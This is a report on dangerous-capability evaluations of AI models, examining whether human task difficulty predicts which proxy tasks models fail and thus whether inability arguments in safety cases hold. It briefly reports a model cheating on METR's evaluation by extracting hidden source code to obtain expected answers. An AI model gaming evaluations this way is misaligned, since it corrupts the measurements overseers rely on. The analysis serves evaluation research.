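# Whether human task difficulty predicts which dangerous-capability tasks AI models fail

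## From a failed test to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm. Evaluators check, for example, whether a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, break into a protected computer network, or do AI research without human direction. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, as do government institutes and independent organisations. The results affect who may use a model and what safeguards it has.

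Companies usually decide in advance what level of ability would call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two such levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

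Judgements of this kind rely on what a model failed to do. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model below CB-2, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that disqualified Mythos 5.1. For cyberattack, OpenAI placed its GPT-5.6 models below Critical, the top level of its risk framework. It reported that in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. How much these failures prove depends on the tasks, and evaluators almost never ask models to carry out the harmful act itself.

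### Threat tasks and proxy tasks

A threat task is the real harmful task, or a step of it, that worries evaluators. Testing a model on one directly is often dangerous or illegal. An evaluator who wanted to know for certain whether a model can help terrorists build a biological weapon would have to let somebody try. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the threat task. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) require that a proxy task be feasible to run on the model and that performance on it correlate with the broader ability that evaluators care about.

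*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of such proxies. For a terrorist seeking a weapon recipe from a chatbot, the proxy is a set of questions about bioweapon development, with a pass mark of 50%. For an AI system that earns money online, copies itself and accumulates power, the proxy is using a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Most people could open such an account in an afternoon, but very few could make a living online while hiding from the internet's administrators.

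Tests also vary in format. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes tests in which a model works as an agent, using tools on its own to carry out activities that an attack would require, tests in which it answers open-ended questions that a person scores, and tests in which it helps human volunteers with a difficult task. Trials with volunteers measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. If unaided volunteers finish 10% of the tasks and assisted volunteers finish 30%, U is 3. If nobody succeeds unaided and somebody succeeds with help, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has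 turned a harmless person into a possible threat.

They also concede that proxies predict imperfectly. They suggest, as an example of a strong enough link, that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25). A proxy could meet that standard and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues wrote about safety cases, which are structured rationales that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe where its developers deploy it. One such rationale, the inability argument, is that a model is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even if it or its user tried. This has to hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. They compare the model to a robber who will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant, so nobody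 has to lock the robber up or know anything about its character.

Their version of the argument starts with a red team, people who play the attackers. The red team lists the strategies by which users or AI systems could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on human demonstrations of the tasks. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not acquire the ability while it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers.

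Goemans and colleagues apply this outline to cyberattack. Their risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, an AI system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. To pass, the developer has to show that the non-expert with the model does not reach the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". That requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people, novice or expert, on the same tasks as the model. Here, the baseline would come from non-experts and apprentices using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues admit that volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers, so even a careful baseline may set the pass mark too high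 or too low.

Human difficulty affects more of this scheme than the pass mark. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot enable the basic scenarios is unlikely to be a serious worry in others. Clymer and colleagues recommend also testing easier versions of a dangerous task, so that the margin of safety is the distance between the hardest version the model manages and the real attack. Both recommendations make sense if tasks get harder for models in roughly the same order as for people. If they do not, a model may be incapable in the basic scenario but capable in an advanced one, and the margin would reflect how much harder the real attack is for people, not for the model.

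Inability arguments stop working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rate them weak for very capable systems, since an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that they would fail within a year. OpenAI made an inability argument about cyberattack for GPT-5.6 but could no longer do so for GPT-6 Astra, which it announced as its first model to reach the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic still used the argument for novel weapons when it kept the later Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed it.

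### Four premises

Without the parts about red teams and future changes to the model, the step from a failed test to a missing ability looks like this:

1. The proxy task is easier for people than the threat task.
2. What is harder for people is harder for the model.
3. The model fails the proxy task.
4. The failure reflects the model and not weak elicitation.

Therefore the model would fail the threat task.

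Let *a* be the model's ability, and let *m*(proxy) and *m*(threat) be how hard the proxy task and the threat task are for the model. Premises 3 and 4 imply that *a* < *m*(proxy). Premises 1 and 2 imply that *m*(proxy) < *m*(threat), so *a* < *m*(threat). Without *m*(proxy) < *m*(threat), the failed test would not show that the model is unable to do the threat task.

Premise 1 is usually the least controversial. Evaluators can time people on the proxy. They cannot time anyone making a weapon, but experts rarely doubt that making one is harder than answering questions about it.

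Premise 3 sometimes depends on what evaluators decide to count as failure. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests advanced models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure, and instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

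Premise 4 concerns elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated tries. Performance depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. In its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes with its own harness and estimated less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, though on a slightly different set of tasks. An evaluator who had tried only the Codex harness would have reported a much weaker model.

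How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on which attackers they are concerned about. Goemans and colleagues accept light elicitation if the attacker is unsophisticated, but require the best available methods if the attacker is a state, which may have better training data than the evaluators. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators write down the assumed attacker beforehand and base the elicitation on it. It adds that a trial that gives volunteers too little time may underestimate real adversaries, because the volunteers spend the first part getting oriented.

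Careless elicitation also makes comparisons with people misleading. The 2024 essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a test by the start-up Future House in which models did far worse than PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Only the researchers could use tools.

This work on elicitation does not address premise 2. Even if an evaluator gets a model's best performance on the proxy, a failure there is not evidence that the model would fail the threat task unless the order of difficulty is the same for the model as for people. The rest of this report is about premise 2.

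### A harmless example

METR reported, in the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that earlier AI agents could solve many hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when organising a simple party or stocking a vending machine. Nearly everyone would call organising a simple party easier than solving a challenging programming problem that takes a skilled engineer an hour, and most people could not solve the programming problem at all.

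Now suppose the programming is the dangerous job and an evaluator uses the party as its proxy. The party is easier for people, so premise 1 holds. The agent botches the party even though the evaluator did everything possible to help it. The evaluator wrongly concludes that the agent cannot write the program, and only premise 2 is false. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, also found many tasks that were quick for people and hard for the agents.

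METR used the same observation to support its own inability argument. It tested agents on tidy software tasks, where they do comparatively well, while the harms it had in mind (a tenfold acceleration of AI research, or an AI that survives online and evades the police) require reliability in messy conditions, where agents do worse. METR therefore treated its measurements as a rough upper bound on real ability. It projected that OpenAI's agents would stay below a time horizon of 20 hours over the next six months, and judged this too low for either harm. This reasoning is sound as long as the model is stronger at the proxy tasks than at the threat task. If the proxy instead exposes a weakness and the threat task needs only the model's strengths, the test can understate the model's dangerous ability.

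### False reassurance and false alarm

A proxy can mislead in two ways.

| | The model could not do the threat task | The model could do the threat task |
|---|---|---|
| **The model fails the proxy** | Correct reassurance | False reassurance |
| **The model passes the proxy** | False alarm | Correct alarm |

An inability argument relies only on a model's failures. If the model passes the proxy, the developer can't make the argument and has to run harder tests or rely on safeguards. A false alarm may therefore hurt the company and people who wanted to use the model for good purposes, but it can't lead an inability argument to a false conclusion. False reassurance does, and the damage is greatest in that case because a developer who believes that a model cannot cause a harm has little reason to watch for it.

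Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real effect is the worse mistake in a study of dangerous uplift. Behavioural scientists normally worry more about reporting an effect that does not exist. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, which they suggest setting at a ratio of 5. They do not accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, and ask developers to show that any effect falls within limits set in advance.

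Companies have sometimes chosen to risk overestimating a model's dangerous abilities rather than underestimating them. OpenAI treated its GPT-5 thinking model as High capability in biology and chemistry. According to a copy of OpenAI's text at ConductAtlas, a site that logs changes to such pages, the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice create severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

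On the other side, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* points out that strong safeguards are expensive and that whenever an AI passes a test, a sceptic can say that causing real harm is harder still. It proposes a demanding trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet, each with $50,000 and perhaps three months. Success in such a trial would be difficult to dismiss. But the essay takes for granted that if an AI fails the present tests, "it's probably safe".

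That is true if premise 2 is true. Evaluators usually guard against false reassurance by choosing an easy proxy, assuming that whoever fails it will also fail the harder task. This works well enough for people, since someone who cannot measure a few microlitres of liquid could not assemble a virus. But a task that is easier for people may be just as hard for a model, or harder. The party was a very easy proxy for the programming problem, and that did not make the agent's failure informative.

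## What it means for human difficulty to predict model failure

Premise 2 of the inability argument holds that what is harder for people is harder for the model. Testing this requires a measure of each kind of difficulty. "Hard for people" can mean that a task takes a long time, that few people manage it, that it requires years of training, or that it demands a good eye or a steady hand. These often go together, but a proxy task can be easier than the threat task in one sense and harder in another.

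### Hard for people in what sense

Human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete a task, is the most common measure of difficulty. It is easy to record and puts an hour of programming and a week of it on one scale, but it works badly for long, routine jobs. A clerk might need two weeks to search ten thousand pages of records for every mention of a name, though the work is easy, while a riddle might take a minute for the few people who see the trick. By human time, the search is thousands of times harder than the riddle, but it may be easier for a computer. Epoch AI, a research institute, pointed out in 2025 that AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that most people would need days to read. The 2025 essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes the same complaint about human achievements. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory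 and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard.

For the riddle, the share of people who succeed is a better guide than time. Suppose ten people try it, nine give up after an hour, and one solves it in two minutes. Its human time is two minutes, because the usual method ignores failed attempts. That method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues left failures out because the contractors they timed often failed from boredom, interruptions or lack of expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded them for giving up early and moving on to another task. But they concede that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts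 succeeded. Short tasks can have low success rates too. On a benchmark of simple computer tasks that Epoch AI cites, people took a median of 112 seconds and still failed more than a quarter of the time.

Human completion time also leaves out training, because the people being timed are already trained. An interpreter can translate a Finnish sentence in seconds, but only after years of study. To measure the effect of this kind of preparation, Kwa and colleagues gave real jobs from one of METR's own software projects to the people who maintained it and to skilled contractors who had never seen it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93. AI models failed it in all 30 attempts. That is about what their results on other tasks predicted if the job is rated by the contractor's time, whereas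 the maintainer's time would make it a trivial job. Biology tests also require choosing whose time to use, since a step that takes a virologist ten minutes might take a novice months to learn.

Physical and perceptual skills are easy to overlook because nearly everyone has them. Making coffee takes a few minutes, needs almost no training and rarely goes wrong, so it counts as easy on the other three measures. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. It also reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen than for software tasks.

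### The success curve and the time horizon

Most of the evidence on premise 2 uses human time, since no other measure of human difficulty exists for so many tasks. Researchers record which tasks a model passes and then fit this curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log2(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of success. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number a represents the model's ability, and each doubling of t lowers the log odds by b. If b is 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

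The time horizon, h, is the human time at which p is one half. There the left side is zero, so log2(h) = a / b and h = 2^(a/b). The curve can then be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b · log2(h / t)

and a task's chance of success depends only on b and on how many doublings separate the task from the horizon. A horizon of four hours does not mean that the model works for four hours. METR notes that when models solve tasks they are usually much faster than people.

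The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At b = 0.6, the human time at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.54 and 0.69. Epoch AI extended the curve to 99% and got a horizon of less than a minute for a model whose 50% horizon was an hour, though it warned that the data at that extreme were too sparse to trust.

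*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the p in the curve as a model's expected success on tasks that take humans time t, drawn from a particular pool of tasks. The horizon therefore depends on both the model and the pool, so one model can have a horizon of hours on software tasks and minutes on coffee tasks. Because p is an average, it also doesn't show how much tasks of the same length differ from each other.

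### Difficulty for models

Item-response theory measures those differences. Psychologists use it to analyse exams. From a table of which pupils answered which questions correctly, it estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. A question is difficult if only the strongest pupils get it right, however easy it looked to whoever set it. Replace pupils with AI models and questions with tasks, and the simplest version is

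log(p / (1 − p)) = a − m

where a is the model's ability, as before, and m is the task's model difficulty. The estimate of m comes from which models pass and fail the task, and human time need not enter into it. Suppose two tasks each take a person one hour, and nearly every recent model passes the first while only the best model passes the second. Then the second has a higher m, although t is the same for both.

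The time-horizon curve follows from setting m = b · log2(t), which assumes that human time alone determines how hard a task is for models. Kwa and colleagues made this substitution deliberately, to get an answer in hours, which are easy to understand, whereas item-response theory gives ability scores in arbitrary units. METR (2026) has since called human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models".

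Nguyen and Fithian combine the two approaches. They estimate m for each task and then see how it relates to human time, allowing for a spread among tasks of equal length. This lets them test separately whether human time predicts model difficulty and whether each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. On METR's software tasks, they found that human time predicts model difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they ignore the spread and describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. METR's alternative fits mostly lengthened the 80% horizons, so the size of the error remains in dispute.

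Estimating a task's model difficulty, m, directly requires running models on the task, and evaluators almost never run them on threat tasks. They have to infer m instead, usually from how hard the task is for people, and that inference is only as reliable as premise 2.

### Three claims of rising strength

Once model difficulty and human difficulty have separate measures, premise 2 could mean any of the following:

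1. Success falls with human difficulty on average. For example, a model passes a smaller share of eight-hour tasks than of one-hour tasks.
2. People and models rank tasks alike. Of any two tasks, the one that is harder for people has the higher m.
3. A model that fails a task fails every task that is harder for people.

The first claim concerns groups of tasks and can be true even if, in many individual pairs, the model is more likely to succeed at the task people find harder. The second allows no such pairs. The third also rules out reversals caused by chance. Even if people and models agree on the order of difficulty, a model with a 60% chance at an easy task and a 40% chance at a hard one will sometimes fail the easy one and pass the hard one.

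An inability argument is about a particular proxy and a particular threat task, so it needs *m*(threat) to exceed *m*(proxy) for that pair. The second claim guarantees this. The third claim would let an evaluator draw the conclusion from one failed test. Without it, the derivation in the first section has a gap, because it assumes that a failed proxy shows *a* < *m*(proxy). In the equation above, *a* < *m* means that the model succeeds less than half the time, which one failure cannot establish.

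Studies of human time and model success mostly report a correlation, which supports the first claim but falls well short of the second. Suppose that log human time and model difficulty both follow bell curves and that log human time accounts for half of the variation in model difficulty, a correlation of about 0.71. For two tasks picked at random, the one that takes people longer will then be the easier one for models one time in four. If log human time accounts for only a quarter of the variation, the level Vaccaro and colleagues suggested for a useful proxy, this will happen one time in three.

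An inversion is a pair of tasks that people and a model rank in opposite order of difficulty, such as the party and the programming problem from the first section. Whether a pair is an inversion can depend on whose difficulty counts. Adding comments to ten files, which the models failed to do, was easier than many tasks they passed if difficulty is measured by the maintainers' time, but not if it is measured by the contractors' time.

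Evaluators look for proxies that are much easier for people than the threat task, which makes an inversion less likely than in a randomly chosen pair. If human time again explains half of the variation, and tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to thirty hours, a six-hour threat task would be easier for the model than a five-minute proxy only about one time in twelve. This is the best statistical case for relying on easy proxies, but it treats departures from the trend as random. If models are bad at a whole class of things that people find easy, and the proxy belongs to that class, an inversion is much more likely.

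A model has a jagged profile if it is strong on some tasks that people find hard and weak on some that they find easy. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls this "spikiness" and notes that there isn't much agreement about the nature of the spikes. The profile is jagged only relative to people, whose own profile would look jagged if tasks were ordered by how hard they are for models. A reader commenting on the essay compares AI models to aliens with enormous working memories. Among people, working memory goes with general ability, but among such aliens it might hardly matter, because something else would limit their performance.

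Even so, the third claim is intuitively very appealing. The same essay, though sceptical of time horizons throughout, says that if models routinely fail because they can't work a computer cursor, it is reasonable to guess that they can't yet improve themselves recursively either. The models of 2025 may well have been unable to do so, but their trouble with cursors is weak evidence for this, since a model can rewrite training code through text commands without a cursor.

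### One failure and many

Suppose a hypothetical model has a time horizon of 4 hours, b is 0.6, and the curve is exactly right. A 1-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the log odds of success are 1.2 and the model passes 77% of such tasks. An 8-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the log odds are −0.6 and the model passes 35%. The first claim is true of this model by construction. Now suppose we pick one task of each length at random, and the outcomes are independent.

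| | Passes the 8-hour task | Fails the 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the 1-hour task** | 27% | 50% |
| **Fails the 1-hour task** | 8% | 15% |

About 8% of the time, the model fails the 1-hour task, which is easier for people, and passes the 8-hour task. An evaluator might accept a risk of that size. But once the evaluator has seen the model fail the 1-hour task, only the bottom row applies, and there the model passes the 8-hour task in 8 cases out of 23, or 35%. Its chance of passing was also 35% before the test, so the failure provides no reassurance.

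This is because the example assumes that the evaluator knows the model's horizon exactly. In practice the evaluator doesn't, and a failure is some evidence that the horizon is short. A model with a 4-hour horizon fails 23% of 1-hour tasks, and a model with a 15-minute horizon fails 77%. If the two horizons are equally likely at first, a single failure raises the probability of the 15-minute horizon from 50% to 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that the horizon is 4 hours. If the model instead attempts ten different 1-hour tasks and passes two, the odds in favour of the 15-minute horizon are more than a thousand to one.

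The ten tasks have to be different, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task. If each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, about 60% of these sets would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Whatever stops a model on the first attempt tends to stop it on the others. The invented model would fail eight independent attempts at a 1-hour task less than once in 100,000 times, but real models regularly have runs of failures like this, so eight failures on one task are little more evidence than one failure.

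Errors in human time are another reason to want many tasks, because some of the errors then cancel out. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so a task recorded as taking an hour might really take 20 minutes or three hours. For 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the human time was an expert's estimate because no valid timings existed.

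Isolated failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial for it. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task that takes humans under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The failures had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks.

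The number of tasks an evaluator needs depends on how low a success rate they want to establish. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's original set. If a model failed all 14, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The model would have to fail all of about 300 tasks to bring that limit below 1%. METR also gives a figure of about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time for measuring whether a model is 99% reliable.

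An evaluator who has a failure rate can make a version of the inability argument that needs only the first claim. At b = 0.6, going from 1-hour to 8-hour tasks cuts the odds of success to about a sixth. The model with a 15-minute horizon, which passes 23% of 1-hour tasks, should therefore pass about 5% of 8-hour tasks. To infer a success rate of 1% on 8-hour tasks, the evaluator would need the model to pass at most about 6% of 1-hour tasks. This standard is much stricter than requiring the model to fail a test. The inference also assumes that the threat task is an ordinary 8-hour task, no better suited to the model than the rest.

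Even the 5% is an average, so the model might have a 5% chance of passing each 8-hour task, or it might reliably pass one in twenty and fail the rest. The unanimity that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests the second is closer to the truth. In that case, most attackers would get nothing from the model, but an attacker whose plan happened to depend on a task it can do would get help that works nearly every time.

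## Software tasks: how well human completion time predicts success

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from software. Skilled people have made timed attempts at a few hundred software tasks, and dozens of AI models have attempted the same tasks many times. METR built this collection to track how fast AI is improving, but it can also be used to check whether tasks that take people longer are harder for models.

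### The first timings

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks from three suites. The 66 shortest are single steps from a programmer's day that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a suite of software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the solver writes a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. The remaining seven are AI research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each.

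METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. They nearly always succeeded at the seconds-long tasks, but only 286 of their 558 attempts at the two suites of longer tasks succeeded. A task's human time is the geometric mean duration of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks without timings, METR used researchers' estimates.

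Each model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models and compared it with the logarithm of human time. The longer a task took people, the less often models succeeded. Human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in success between tasks (the reported R² is 0.83 in one place and about 0.80 in another). If both quantities followed bell curves, then for two tasks picked at random, models would succeed more often on the one that takes people longer about one time in seven.

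Averaging over 16 models with eight attempts each makes this relationship look tidier than it is for any single model, because it cancels out much of the luck and many of the models' individual peculiarities. An inability argument, however, is about one model. Different models tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so one model's failures are a good but incomplete guide to another's.

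Success also drops abruptly between the seconds-long suite and HCAST. The short tasks are single steps, while HCAST tasks mostly need several, so some of the overall correlation may come from this difference. Within the longer suites, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 marks of "messiness", such as whether the problem was novel or the environment kept changing. Among tasks that took humans equally long, models did worse on the messier ones.

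### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released a larger version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 73 more HCAST tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The new version has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

Typically about four people attempted each task. Nguyen and Fithian counted 29% of the human times as experts' estimates. The share is much higher for the long tasks, since METR has timings for only five of the 31, so "human time" at the top of the scale mostly means how long somebody thought the task would take. METR also cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about the task than a professional who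 does similar work every day.

When METR changed its tasks and testing software, the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributed most of these shifts to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the new software. If human completion time alone determined how hard a task is for models, new tasks with accurate human times would have changed these estimates little beyond chance.

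### Converting human time into model difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to check whether each doubling of human completion time makes a task harder for models by the same amount, as METR's curve assumes.

They started from a version of METR's curve in which all models share the same slope *b*, because METR's own tests had shown that this version predicts unseen tasks better than one with a separate slope for each model. They then replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly together:

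log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · f(log2 t)

Here f may bend but never falls, and it is the same for all 26 models. Sharing one curve matters, since METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model and found that these did no better than the straight line, probably because each model had too few results to determine its own curve.

Their second version gives every task its own model difficulty:

m = f(log2 t) + u + e

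The term u is the part shared by tasks in the same family, one of 79 groups of similar tasks, and e is whatever remains. If u and e were always zero, human time would determine model difficulty. The further they tend to be from zero, the more often a task will be much easier or harder for models than expected from its human completion time.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the three versions by splitting the families into five groups and predicting the results on each group from a fit to the other four. Both new versions were more accurate on average than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three versions gave nearly the same curve.

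Across tasks that take humans from seconds to 30 hours, human time strongly predicts model difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian compare their curve with a line along which human time would explain half of the variation in model difficulty. They count prediction as good if the curve is about as steep as this line or steeper. Their curve meets this standard overall, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

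They don't identify the cause. The tasks in this band might share some demand that has little to do with length, or the flat stretch might be an accident of which tasks METR included. Similar stretches elsewhere are hard to rule out. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the trend to continue for tasks longer than the present 30-hour limit, where the curve could be unusually flat or steep. Many threat tasks are in that range because they would take a person weeks or months.

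Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores for the models, once rescaled, matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). Their own time horizons matched METR's less well. METR's figures may therefore be better read as scores for general software ability than as the human completion time at which a model succeeds half the time. A published horizon of ten minutes shows where a model ranks among others, but the model may succeed noticeably more or less than 50% of the time on ten-minute tasks.

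### Failures that belong to particular tasks

The spread among tasks of equal length also shows up in repeated attempts. When a model attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, while the straight-line curve predicts about 60% if attempts are independent.

Suppose a model passes half of all four-hour tasks. If each attempt were a coin toss, eight attempts at the same task would all pass or all fail less than 1% of the time. If the model could always do half of the tasks and never do the other half, the eight attempts would always agree. The coin-toss prediction for METR's data is as high as 60% because most tasks are well above or well below a given model's horizon, so its chance of passing them is far from 50%. The observed rate of agreement is much closer to what we would expect if a model either can or can't do a given task.

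Another measure is how much shorter a model's horizon becomes if it must pass all four of four attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance of passing all four would require an 84% chance on each, and at the slopes Kwa and colleagues found, this would make the horizon five to nine times shorter. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a fit to METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon was only about 2.3 times shorter.

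The agreement might come from server problems, since evaluators often launch several attempts together and one problem could make them all fail. Zhao compared pairs of attempts started at about the same time with pairs started further apart, and found no sign that those started close together agreed more often. The test could easily have missed a small effect, though.

So models fail mostly because of lasting features of the task, or of how a particular model handles it, and human time captures only part of this. Nguyen and Fithian needed both explanations. Even after giving each task its own difficulty, they had to allow a model's attempts at the same task to be more alike than its ability and the task's difficulty would predict. A model can repeatedly fail a task that weaker models pass.

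This makes failure on a proxy task stronger evidence about the proxy itself, but weaker evidence about the threat task, than it would be if failures were bad luck. A model that fails a proxy several times with good elicitation very probably can't do it, but the cause may be something the threat task doesn't involve.

### Why the correlation shrinks in a narrow band

Age predicts reading ability very well among children between 4 and 14, but hardly at all within one school class, because classmates are almost the same age. Such small age differences can't explain much of the variation in reading, while everything else that affects reading still varies.

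Human time works the same way. Let V be the variance of log2 human time in a set of tasks, and let σ be the typical scatter of model difficulty around the trend, measured in doublings of human time. Then

R² = V / (V + σ²)

Suppose tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, and that R² over this whole range is 0.81. Then σ is about 2.3 doublings, so a typical task is as hard for models as one that takes people five times as long or a fifth as long. Keeping the same trend and scatter, but looking only at tasks within narrower bands, gives this:

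| Human time of the tasks | Share of variation in model difficulty that human time explains |
|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | 81% |
| 1 minute to 30 hours | 64% |
| 1 hour to 30 hours | 27% |
| 1 hour to 8 hours | 12% |
| 4 hours to 8 hours | 2% |

A very strong correlation measured over five orders of magnitude can therefore be nearly useless for telling a four-hour task from an eight-hour one. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the trend is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is an additional problem. If the trend had continued through that range at its usual slope, human time would still explain about 19% of the variation there, based on the figures above.

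We can use the same scatter to estimate how often a pair of tasks is an inversion. If the threat task takes people six hours and the proxy takes five minutes, the threat task will be easier for the model about one time in thirty, compared with one in twelve in the earlier example, which assumed a weaker relationship. If the threat task takes eight hours and the proxy takes one, an inversion will happen nearly one time in five. If the threat task takes only twice as long as the proxy, it will happen almost two times in five.

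Evaluators can't always use very short proxies to argue that a model is unable to do a threat task, because the argument needs proxies the model fails, and a capable model passes most short ones. METR says that even Time Horizon 1.1 has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. The remaining failures will mostly be on tasks that take people many hours. As models improve, the proxies they still fail are closer in human completion time to the threat task, until that time is a poor guide to which of the two is harder for the model. For example, an evaluator concerned about a 16-hour threat task may have only eight-hour proxies that the model fails.

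Using many proxies removes only part of the uncertainty. Enough eight-hour tasks would give a precise measure of how well the model does on the average eight-hour task, because their peculiarities cancel out. But the threat task is a single task, so its peculiarities still matter. On the same assumptions, a 16-hour threat task would still be easier for models than the average eight-hour task about one time in three.

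### BRIDGE

METR's data begin with human time and ask how often models succeed. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, worked in the other direction. They estimated each task's model difficulty by item-response theory, without using human time, and then checked whether the two agreed. Their version of the theory has an extra number for each task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = d · (a − m)

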